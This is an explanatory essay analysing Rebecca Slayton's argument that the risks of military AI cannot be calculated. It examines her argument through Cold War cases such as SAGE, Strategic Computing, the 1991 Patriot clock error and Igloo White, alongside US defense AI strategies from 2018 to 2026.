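# Rebecca Slayton's "The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence: A Brief History"

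## Slayton's essay and its claim that AI risk cannot be calculated

*The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Rebecca Slayton, is a short essay on the risks of military artificial intelligence (AI). Slayton, a historian of computing and security at Cornell University, looks for those risks in the history of older American systems, from the air defense computers of the 1950s to armed drones. She argues that nobody can reliably calculate what may go wrong when a military relies on intelligent machines, but that this history gives a fair idea of the kinds of problems to expect.

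Slayton's essay began as a paper for a two-day colloquium on emerging technologies, held in autumn 2019 by Perry World House, a center for global affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. Four members of the panel on AI and international security wrote papers beforehand, which Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues introduced in *Policy Roundtable* for the Texas National Security Review. Its sister publication, the defense site War on the Rocks, ran Slayton's paper on June 8, 2020, without the endnotes, the only place where she gives the source of the idea behind her main claim. She had already applied that idea in *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of how computer experts gained influence in American debates over missile defense. The book won the Computer History Museum Prize in 2015, according to *Rebecca Slayton*, a profile by CISAC, a research center at Stanford.

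### The argument and its four risks

Slayton starts from the Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy, which proposes to speed the adoption of AI through "a culture of experimentation and calculated risk-taking". She asks which calculated risks AI might bring and argues that these risks cannot be calculated. They are emergent, meaning that they arise from interactions among software, people and institutions, so nobody can identify them by examining any single part. Planners can still learn from history which kinds are likely. She concludes that a military that wants to manage risk with AI will have to cultivate human capacities such as empathy and self-reflection, and keep revising the assumptions built into its machines, a conclusion she calls perhaps counterintuitive.

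Slayton uses *model* broadly, to mean any set of assumptions about the world or about users that designers build into a machine. A trained AI model is one example. A *script*, a term she takes from Madeleine Akrich, is the pattern of action that a design lays down for its users, as a film script does for actors. Scripts shape what users do but do not completely determine it. They matter most where people and machines work closely together, and Slayton thinks this arrangement is more central to the risks than machines that imitate people.

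Her four kinds of risk all come out of one sentence. Models of how machines process information, and models of how people and machines interact, can each be flawed by accident or manipulated on purpose. She does not draw the table, but it is easy to draw from her examples:

| | Flawed by accident | Manipulated on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine gathers and processes information | Circumstances change and the model no longer fits them (Patriot missile defense, 1991) | An enemy feeds the machine false signals (Igloo White sensors, Vietnam War) |
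| How people and machines interact | The script serves a narrow task and harms the wider strategy (drone operators) | Users pick up machine-like habits that others exploit (social media bots) |

The lower row is more original than the upper one. Better sensors and algorithms might correct a faulty picture of the world, but they do little to fix a script that requires judgments people cannot make. The drone case fits its cell only loosely. Part of Slayton's complaint is that the script exposes civilians to more risk in return for the safety of American troops. Somebody presumably chose that trade-off, so "by accident" is a poor description of it.

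Slayton's opening also plays somewhat on the word "calculated". In ordinary speech, a commander who takes a calculated risk has weighed it, but not necessarily put a number on it. The department's phrase, an epigraph from the broader National Defense Strategy, does not imply a numerical calculation. To challenge the department, Slayton therefore has to show that planners cannot even list what they should weigh, not just that they lack a number. For this she relies on the idea of "arbitrary complexity".

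### Arbitrary complexity and the Star Wars dispute

The phrase comes from the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that no single invention would make software ten times cheaper, simpler or more reliable within a decade. He separated the accidental difficulties of programming, which better tools remove, from the essential ones, which remain. One essential difficulty is conformity. Physicists can trust that general laws underlie a complicated object, but much of the complexity in software is "forced without rhyme or reason by the many human institutions and systems" that it must fit. These differ from one another and change over time simply because different people designed them, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove the resulting complexity.

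Brooks was explaining why software is hard to build, which is a different question from whether anyone can calculate its risks. Insurers estimate the risk of car crashes well without understanding any particular driver. So Slayton's premise needs a further step, and other parts of Brooks's paper support it better than the phrase she quotes. He observes that a large program has too many possible states to enumerate, and traces unreliability to that. He also observes that people try successful software at the edge of its original purpose or beyond. Insurers' estimates work because next year's driving conditions resemble last year's. If people keep using software in new conditions, its past record stops being a reliable guide to its risks.

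Slayton takes this step herself in an earlier article, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* (2014). American policy at the time called for missile defenses that were "proven" and "adaptable", and she argued that no defense could be both. The software has to connect interceptors, radars, satellites and consoles with the procedures of American, European, Japanese and South Korean commands. Some of these commands distrust each other, and export laws restrict what they may share. In tests, the Navy's SM-3 interceptor had hit its target in 19 of 23 attempts, the Army's THAAD system in 11 of 11, and the ground-based system that protects the United States in 8 of 16. Slayton did not dispute these scores, but argued that they applied only to the test range, where the crew knows within a few hours when the missile will come.

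A small change in conditions can upset software that has worked well. In 2007 six F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii toward Japan, and their computers crashed as they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots lost navigation, fuel readings and most communications, and followed their refueling tankers home in clear weather. Engineers had a fix within 48 hours. Slayton concludes that software becomes reliable only when people put it to real use and correct the errors that turn up, and that even then it is proven only for the conditions in which it has been used.

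A measured failure rate holds where somebody measured it, but nobody knows beforehand how far it holds elsewhere. This claim is more careful than the one in the 2020 essay and, though not beyond dispute, easier to defend.

Computer experts were already making arguments of this kind against missile defense in the 1960s, but according to R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?*, these were easy to dismiss as pessimism. Their arguments carried more weight in the 1980s, during the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 and critics nicknamed Star Wars. In her articles *Speaking as scientists* and *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton compared how physicists and computer experts responded to the proposal. Physicists treated the shield as an idealized system under physical laws, so they could reason about it mathematically. Computer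 experts saw a complex and faulty system, and persuaded people mostly by appealing to common sense. Officials disregarded the software objections at first, according to Physics World's review of her book. Then in 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel, saying that nobody could write reliable software for the shield, and the story reached the front page of the New York Times. In R&D World, Slayton asks how a system more complex than any in daily use could work correctly the first time.

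Computer experts did not all agree with Parnas. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, notes that Slayton found both professions divided over whether a safe and reliable defense was feasible. Events did not settle the matter either, because the shield of the 1980s was, in Cimbala's account, more an aspiration with a research program than a design ready to deploy. The argument was still being discussed two decades later, when Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, called it "straightforward and even plausible".

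The missile shield is an extreme precedent for AI. It had to work the first time, against an opponent, without a full rehearsal. Software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail runs every day, so its users soon learn how often it is wrong. Parnas's objection is much weaker for software of this kind.

### Which risks can anyone measure?

Carol Kuntz, who spent part of her career on strategy and planning at the Defense Department, seems to take the opposite view to Slayton's. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz (2025) urges the department to develop tools that "measure, manage, and predict the accuracy of algorithms". She mainly has in mind a network that would find enemy targets across a theater of war, assign weapons to them and fire, in some crises without waiting for a person. She thinks the United States needs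 such a network to deter China, and that no one could responsibly authorize it without a confident prediction of its effects.

Kuntz herself says that nobody can make that prediction today. Some individual programs have excellent measures of their own, but she found no sign of measures that work across the department, or of a serious effort to create them. She and Slayton largely agree about the present situation, but Kuntz attributes it to missing tools that the department should build, while Slayton attributes it to the kind of system involved.

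Some risks of AI can be measured. In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven, the targeting-support software now in wide American use, against human analysts. Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and the analysts 84 percent, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Those figures would have been useful to anyone deciding in 2024 whether to trust Maven with similar images. Taken literally, Slayton's claim that the risks of AI "cannot be reliably calculated" rules out such measurements.

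An error rate measured in testing may not hold when conditions change. Suppose a system errs in 5 percent of test cases, and 10 percent of the cases it meets in war are of a kind the test didn't include. If it still errs in 5 percent of the familiar cases, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.5 percent, if it gets every new case right, to 14.5 percent, if it gets every new case wrong. If half the cases are new, the range is 2.5 to 52.5 percent. Kuntz's tools could narrow these ranges through tests on more varied cases and studies of how errors arise. But the share of new cases depends on a future war, in which a competent enemy will try to raise it.

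Some AI outputs are hard to score. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, distinguishes identifications from plans. If a system identifies an object as a tank, an operator can in principle go back and check, and engineers can retrain the system if it was wrong. The usual signs of reliability help least when a system proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy will do. If a commander rejects a plan, nobody learns how it would have turned out.

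The risks in the lower row of the table are more measurable than Slayton's essay suggests. Kuntz lists users' misreading of results as one of three main sources of error, along with flawed training data and flawed algorithms, and experimenters can count how often operators accept a wrong recommendation. They cannot easily measure harm to a broader strategy, which may take years to appear and has many causes. Slayton's premise therefore seems too broad as stated, but it holds up well for whole systems of people and machines facing an enemy in unfamiliar conditions, which are common in war.

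### What the Defense Department has said about risk

Slayton also criticizes the 2018 strategy because it "has almost nothing to say" about the risks of developing and using AI. The full strategy is classified. The Defense Department approved it in June 2018 and released only a summary in February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Slayton's notes cite the summary.

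Her charge is too strong, judging by that text. Ethics and safety are one of the strategy's five strands and fill more than a page of a 17-page document. The department promises research on systems that have fewer accidents, behave less unexpectedly and better resist hacking and "adversarial spoofing", the danger in the upper right of the table. It also promises to consider the "emergent effects" that arise when systems interact, which is close to Slayton's premise, and warns that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complex work. Brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail sharply outside the conditions it was built for, is also a theme of Horowitz and his co-editors, though Slayton never uses the word.

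Her complaint still has some merit. The department treats these dangers as subjects for research and describes no case in which one of them does harm. It is far more specific about the consequences of not adopting AI: obsolete weapons, weaker alliances and lost markets. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* gives much the same reading as Slayton, that the department had presented its embrace of AI in "solely positive terms".

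In February 2020, before Slayton's essay appeared, the department added five ethical principles to its position. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "reliable", the department promised to test each AI system within "explicit, well-defined uses" for as long as the system is in service. Under "governable", it promised the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Slayton does not mention the principles, perhaps because she had written her paper the previous autumn, but the link between testing and defined uses closely resembles her 2014 argument. Five years later, Kuntz found the principles worthy but "far from enough", because a commander cannot use them to make a prediction.

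The department has since changed its emphasis. The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, and its new AI strategy is a six-page memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth, dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, a word AI researchers use for the match between what a system does and what people intend it to do. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, security approvals, and contracting and hiring rules, and a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Under "Responsible AI", he asks for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage limits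 beyond those set by law.

Hegseth ranks delay as the greater of the two risks but offers no calculation to support this. He orders measures of deployment speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but no general measure of how often systems err. He may still be right about delay, but if AI risk cannot be calculated, as Slayton claims, no calculation could prove him right or wrong.

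Her 2014 article even lends his policy some support. If software becomes reliable only through real use, then giving it to operators and collecting their feedback "within days not years", as the memo puts it, is a sensible way to find errors. But the 30-day rule works against this, because a model that replaces another after a few months has no field record of its own, and what operators learned about the old one may not apply to it. Someone also has to record how the models perform, and Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025 and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

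## Machines that imitate people and machines that work with them

Slayton finds two ideas of AI in the Defense Department's 2018 strategy. The first, which she calls *mimesis*, from the Greek for imitation, is the design of machines that mimic human work. The second is *symbiosis*, in which people and machines work closely together and each contributes a different kind of intelligence. Biologists use that term for unlike organisms living in close association. The department defined AI as the capacity of machines to do jobs that usually take human intelligence. Slayton presents this as the strategy's definition of mimesis, although that label is her own.

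Slayton acknowledges that the two ideas overlap. A program that sorts images takes over part of an analyst's job, which frees the analyst to work with it on the rest. But she thinks symbiosis is "arguably the more revolutionary" idea, because interactive computers changed armies and economies less by replacing people than by letting them do new things. Commanders could coordinate forces and change plans faster, companies found new ways to trade, and the spread of personal computers and the Internet improved the image of the United States abroad. The two ideas also carry different risks. People who worry about mimesis ask whether to trust a machine's reasoning over a person's, and researchers have responded with programs that explain their outputs. With symbiosis, a machine can reason well and still be designed in a way that gives its user an impossible job, and an explanation of its output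 does little to fix that.

"Mimesis" does not quite fit everything Slayton puts under it, because a machine can do a human task without doing it the human way. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, distinguishes researchers who copy human methods from engineers who use whatever works from statistics or electrical engineering. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon belonged to the first group, and their General Problem Solver of 1957 worked through a problem much as a person would. The department's definition covers both groups, though many engineers in the second do not think of themselves as AI researchers.

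### From checkers to the light gun

Slayton traces both ideas to the 1950s. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine can be said to think if it imitates a person convincingly. By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom Slayton quotes without naming, had concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. Slayton classes this as mimesis, or imitation, though a program that plays better than its programmer is no longer imitating him.

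Slayton draws mainly on the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider for the case for symbiosis. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reports that he tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. To compare six experiments on speech, he spent several hours converting their data into a common form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the result suggested a division of labor in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. The computers of the day calculated fast enough, but people had to spell out every problem in advance and then wait for the machine. Someone using a computer to direct a battle would spend a day with a programmer, then wait until the following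 week for 47 seconds of calculation, and the battle would be over before the results arrived.

Licklider got the chance to change this in 1962, when he took charge of a computing office at the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA. Slayton credits the office with work on graphical interfaces and on the networks that led to the Internet. She does not mention that it paid for mimesis too. Project MAC, its large program at MIT on sharing one computer among many users, spent roughly a third of a $2.3 million annual budget on AI, according to the National Research Council. The two ideas also shared a military purpose. In 1964 Licklider argued that AI was a key to advanced command and control, the arrangements commanders use to gather information, make decisions and direct forces.

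Slayton thinks ideas of symbiosis owed much to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computerized air defense system the United States built in the 1950s. SAGE collected reports from radars across the country and helped controllers direct the defense. An operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and learn its identity, speed and direction at once, which no other computer of the time allowed. She thinks SAGE also influenced later military systems, up to the Patriot missile defense.

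It is less clear that SAGE itself was symbiotic. Licklider complained that in large "information and control systems" the operators mostly did what designers had failed to automate. He called such systems "semi-automatic", not symbiotic. He did not name SAGE in that passage, but "semi-automatic" is part of its name. Later in the same paper he cited SAGE more favorably, as a system that suggests courses of action. One way to reconcile the two passages is that the screen and light gun suggested a partnership, while the operators did whatever the machine could not. That distinction would have helped Slayton, whose main subject is the jobs that machines create for people.

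### Would SAGE have stopped the bombers?

Slayton does not ask whether SAGE would have worked as a defense. The MIT scientists behind it estimated that such a system could destroy 60 or 70 percent of attacking bombers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Thin Aluminum Line*. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, tested the whole defense in three exercises called Sky Shield between 1960 and 1962. It grounded civil aviation across both countries and, in the first two exercises, sent hundreds of bombers against the continent. At the SAGE center in New Jersey, a computer could follow 400 aircraft at once while operators marked each blip F for friendly or K for "faker".

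NORAD kept the results secret until 1997, when most of them came out. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* gives the main figures. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection, and 40 percent of the aircraft that radar picked up then evaded it by changing formation or altitude. If the bombers had been Soviet, the defense would have intercepted no more than a quarter. SAGE tracked less than a third of the mileage flown within radar coverage. The attackers also forced operators back to tracking by hand simply by dropping chaff, clouds of metal-coated filament that clutter a radar screen.

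These figures do not predict how a real attack would go. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, said that safety restrictions and the absence of simulated nuclear damage had distorted many results. Some of the distortion made the defense look better, because a real enemy would fly lower, as NORAD conceded. The defense also looked worse in some respects because bomber crews strayed from their assigned routes and fighters had to take off to identify them.

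Johnson (2025) finds in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises also exposed weaknesses in the tactics of the US Air Force's bomber crews, who still planned to attack in high formations as in the Second World War. The Air Force switched to single aircraft at low altitude and canceled planned high-altitude bombers. So the air defenses of the time were probably a real danger to bombers attacking in high formations. But Soviet crews could have made the same change, and in Slayton's account SAGE was designed to meet the threat of low-flying bombers.

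SAGE therefore supports only part of Slayton's case. It is good evidence that close interaction between people and computers changed computing, but not that this interaction made the United States much safer from bombers.

### Strategic Computing and the trouble with general tools

Slayton's essay does not mention the Strategic Computing program, DARPA's largest attempt at machine intelligence in the Cold War. War on the Rocks had published an account of the program 17 days earlier, Emma Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). According to Salisbury, DARPA spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on advancing a set of technologies together. Its planners drew them as a pyramid, with microchips and computer architecture at the base, abilities such as vision and speech recognition in the middle, and machine intelligence at the top. The planners blamed earlier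 failures on slow computers, so they put particular hope in parallel processing, which links many processors to work on one problem.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build the underlying technology first and let applications follow. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted specific military machines to drive the research. Cooper prevailed, partly because Kahn's version was not considered sellable in Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The pitch to Congress therefore centered on three applications. The autonomous land vehicle would steer itself by machine vision, the pilot's associate would advise a pilot and understand speech, and the battle management system would help commanders plan. All three would rely on expert systems, programs that turn a specialist's knowledge into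 rules a computer can apply. DARPA hoped eventually to have one general expert system that could serve many purposes.

No one built that general system. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had done well in "microworlds", small artificial settings where they controlled every variable, but a program that could move wooden blocks around a table could not run a freight yard. Strategic Computing had the same problem on a larger scale. Systems that engineers built for one environment did not work in another, so vision software for a self-driving vehicle could not guide machines in a factory. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, had doubted the general goal from the start and redirected the program to narrower military uses. Congress cut the agency's budget at about the same time. A plan for a second phase, which DARPA never released, folded "machine intelligence" into "software".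 After 1988 the program disappeared from annual reports and congressional testimony, and by 1990 its AI goals were gone.

The contrast between mimesis and symbiosis explains little of this. DARPA intended only the land vehicle to work largely alone. The other two applications were partnerships, much as Licklider had imagined, but each needed a machine that could understand speech or reason like a specialist. Slayton says that mimesis can be a means to symbiosis. If so, a partnership can also fail because the machine is not good enough, whatever script it gives its user, but she pays little attention to that possibility.

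Salisbury reports that work on speech and language went much better than work on vision and moved into both military and commercial use. According to the National Research Council, an earlier DARPA speech program in the 1970s had ended in a quarrel over how to test the results. When DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984 under Strategic Computing, managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand and held them every year, and competitors quickly copied whatever scored best. Much of what worked was not strictly mimesis. Two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, had ignored the context and grammar that other researchers were trying to supply, and relied instead on the probability that certain words follow one another. Their company, Dragon Systems, won its first DARPA contract in 1986 and in 1997 sold a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

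DARPA also paid for the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which helped planners check whether they could move troops and supplies as a plan required. Its developers built a prototype in eight weeks, and the military used it to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the 1991 Gulf War. A Commerce Department report of the 1990s stated that this deployment alone had paid back all US government spending on AI research over 30 years. In a more modest version, DART had by 1995 offset 30 years of AI spending by DARPA alone. The two versions differ on whose spending was recovered and by when, so the claim is better read as a sign of large savings than as an audited sum. DART did one job for people who stayed in charge of the plan, so it was far from the general intelligence at the top of the pyramid.

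Salisbury concludes that such gains look small compared with the cost and the original goals, and warns the Defense Department not to "over-promise and under-deliver on grand AI projects". In *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) instead fear that disappointment will again drive funders away from promising research, as it did after Strategic Computing. Horowitz and Kahn had helped introduce the roundtable in which Slayton's paper appeared.

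Slayton gives neither warning. She comes closest when she doubts that "the more precise technology that AI enthusiasts promise" can overcome the distance between a drone operator and the people on the screen. Her point is that the technology might work exactly as promised and still leave the operator unable to tell a wedding party from a group of fighters.

### Why armed forces overestimate technology and war resists it

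Salisbury explains the overselling mainly by competition for money. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, adds causes that would operate even if everyone involved were sincere. People ask whether they can believe welcome evidence but whether they must believe unwelcome evidence, so they hold good news to a lower standard. American officers also learn a "can-do" ethos that makes technical doubts sound like defeatism. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the goal of Reagan's missile shield was so desirable that solutions to any problem would be found. Program managers cannot prove a program's worth if it ends early, so they have every reason to sound hopeful, and outsiders cannot tell whether they believe their forecasts.

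Lin thinks the optimists are sometimes right. He relies on futurist Roy Amara's maxim that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The Navy spent about $500 million and 15 years on an electromagnetic gun before canceling it in 2021. But in 1977 government auditors criticized the satellite navigation project that became GPS because the military had not formally established a need for it, and nearly every American military vehicle and weapon now uses GPS.

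Strategic Computing fits the maxim well. Kahn and his colleagues expected faster computers to open the way to AI, but with the methods of the 1980s they did not. Decades later, more computing power helped make *neural networks* practical. These programs, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, succeeded at recognizing images and translating text, where rule-based programs had struggled. Salisbury's conclusion that AI "simply did not scale up" holds for the program she studied, but the expectation about computing power now looks more premature than mistaken.

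Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives reasons to expect less from better AI in war than in business. He breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Current AI, in his account, makes prediction easier, including the kind that fills in missing information, as when a program labels an image. When one part of a job becomes easier, the parts that go with it become more valuable, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. For prediction, those parts are good data and judgment about what to want. Companies can often secure both, because they repeat the same transactions millions of times under stable rules. Both are harder to secure in war, because wars are rare, enemies hide and change what they do, and people on the same side disagree about the aims. If AI speeds up fighting, as its advocates hope, conditions will also change faster, which will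 make past data a worse guide.

Lindsay's argument gives Slayton's preference for symbiosis a firmer basis than her own history does. She shows that computers created new work for people in the past, and he explains why this should continue as AI makes prediction easier. His argument also implies that automation should do best where military work is most like civilian office work, as in logistics, administration or medicine. DART fits that pattern, and so do two of the four AI successes that Lin lists, a tool that searches policy documents and one that predicts part failures across more than 3,000 Air Force aircraft. Lin's other two process signals from missile-warning satellites and from enemy radars. The radar example fits Lindsay's argument less well, because the enemy decides what its radars emit. It suggests that a narrow task with plenty of signals can suit AI even in combat.

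### Is questioning assumptions a human prerogative?

Slayton ends by saying that the ability to question the assumptions built into machines "is the prerogative and the responsibility of the human, not the machine". She is making a claim about what machines can do and another about who should answer for a decision. Evidence can count against the first, but no test of a machine can settle the second.

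It is too broad as a claim about ability. Licklider, whom Slayton herself cites in support of symbiosis, expected computers to help people by "turning up flaws in the reasoning" and by testing their hypotheses against data. Some programs now do such work. In 2023 Lindsay already listed software debugging among the things AI could do, and bugs often come from assumptions that programmers didn't notice they were making.

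Machines can be much worse at estimating how likely they are to be wrong. Lin describes a test of an experimental program that looked for missiles. Its developers had trained it on views of a single missile from an oblique angle, and the testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 percent of the time and reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Anyone who knew the training images would have had reason to doubt those answers, which is close to what Slayton means by questioning a machine's assumptions. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the limits of newer systems. Neither example shows whether a machine would notice that its goal was a mistake, which is what Slayton most wants people to do when a narrow task undermines a wider strategy.

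The best broad evidence on whether people and machines do better together is discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. They beat the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and fell short of it when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images. By that pattern, analysts who outscored the Maven targeting software in the Army's 2024 test might well have gained from using it, but would stand to lose from overruling it if it later became better than they are.

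The experiments all date from before mid-2023, and most involved decisions far simpler than a commander's. They resemble a person checking a machine's answer more than the long back-and-forth Licklider had in mind. Even so, they are evidence against assuming that partnership is safer or better by default.

A machine may find the flaw in a plan, but it cannot be held responsible in a court-martial. Lindsay notes that commanders and soldiers have to justify their decisions and may face investigation for them. He also calls judgment "a consummately human task". In his example, a program can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. A modern model might guess that quite well from your past behavior, but judgment is still a human task in the sense that the preferences are yours and you are the one who gets wet. The strongest form of Slayton's claim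 is that people should decide what a military machine is for because they bear the consequences and can be held to account.

Keeping that responsibility gets harder as machines improve. An officer who answers for a decision has to be able to tell when the machine's assumptions are wrong, which is difficult when its judgments are usually better than the officer's. Licklider, whom Slayton quotes on the promise of partnership, saw that partnership as an interim before machines came to dominate thinking. He guessed that it might last 15 years, or 10, or 500, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

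## When a machine's model is out of date or deceived

Slayton's first two risks are that changing circumstances make a machine's model of the world wrong, and that an enemy deceives the machine. Her example of the first is a Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War, and her example of the second is a network of sensors that American aircraft dropped over Laos. Both stories are more complicated than her short versions, and the sensors fit the first risk at least as well as the second.

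### How a Patriot battery lost track of a missile

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired at it. Slayton relies on *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), in which the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

A Patriot system tracked a missile by predicting where it would be next. Once the radar had detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict a small region of sky, the *range gate*, where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system treated it as a Scud and could engage it. An error in the time therefore put the gate in the wrong place.

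The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after an hour it read 36,000. The computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by one-tenth. But one-tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as one-third can't be written exactly in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error is 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds, which matches GAO's figure.

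| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

GAO's distances imply a Scud moving at about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift closer to 575 meters. The last column starts from an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after 8 hours and assumes the shift grew in proportion to running time. Officials at the Army's Patriot office said the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so it had passed that limit over three days earlier.

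The Army had received the Israeli measurement on February 11, two weeks before the attack. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for eight hours or more, but confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on February 16. They never used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't specify how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

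Skeel noticed that the clock error alone could not explain the miss. To follow a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are slow by one part in a million, so is the interval between them, and over one second that amounts to about two millimeters of a Scud's flight. He learned that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had added a more accurate time-conversion routine, but not in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer canceled. Skeel does not name his informants and GAO does not mention the routine, but his account explains why the clock error led to a miss, which GAO's leaves open. If he is right, an update meant to help the Patriot handle fast missiles contributed to the failure.

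Slayton mentions the late software but not the warnings or the incomplete update. The warnings are a problem for her claim that nobody can reliably calculate such risks, because from February 11 one line of arithmetic would have given the 20-hour limit. Her claim seems to fit better before the war, when nobody had used a Patriot against Scuds or expected to leave one running for days.

The clock error kept the Patriot battery from trying to intercept the Scud, but a correct clock would not necessarily have saved the soldiers. The Patriot's project manager said the system had succeeded against 70 percent of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that the two main documents behind that claim did not support it.

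### Was this a failure of AI?

One could object that the Patriot just had an ordinary bug. Programmers had written its code by hand about 20 years earlier, and the code didn't learn from examples or imitate human judgment.

But the bug did harm only because of an assumption about how the Patriot would be used, which is the kind of assumption Slayton means by a model. Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. It was supposed to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. After three hours, its clock would be off by about a hundredth of a second, and an aircraft at that speed flies about seven meters in that time. Even if no errors canceled, that would hardly matter. The clock error became dangerous when the Army stationed the batteries permanently beside cities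 and airfields and used them against much faster targets.

The analogy with trained AI systems fits the cause of the Patriot's failure better than the fix. A program trained to recognize vehicles from photographs also depends on assumptions about what it will encounter, but they come from the photographs and nobody wrote them down. The Patriot's engineers could find the faulty calculation and work out when it would become fatal, but a trained system rarely has a limit as exact as 20 hours. Engineers can retrain it on new examples, but then they have to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. However, a system trained on very varied examples may cope with situations its designers never considered.

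### Igloo White and the trucks nobody saw

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. He wanted instead to block the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that carried troops and supplies to South Vietnam. The Air Force had a system for this, called Igloo White, working by late 1967. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes its three parts as sensors along the trail, aircraft that relayed their signals, and a surveillance center that received them.

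Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the number of sensors at about 20,000. Some hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes and picked up the sound of engines and voices. Others stuck in the ground and detected vibration, and a few detected sweat and urine. Aircraft dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive, and had to replace them when the batteries died after a few weeks. The signals were too weak to reach the center in Thailand, so planes circled day and night to relay them. At the center, two of the most powerful IBM computers then available calculated where a convoy was heading and how fast. Analysts had to distinguish trucks from false alarms caused by wind, thunder and especially frogs.

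Slayton takes her account from an excerpt of the historian Paul Edwards's book *The Closed World*, which describes a convoy appearing on the center's screens as a moving white "worm". Computers guided jets to the right square of the map and could release the bombs, usually within five minutes and without any American seeing the target.

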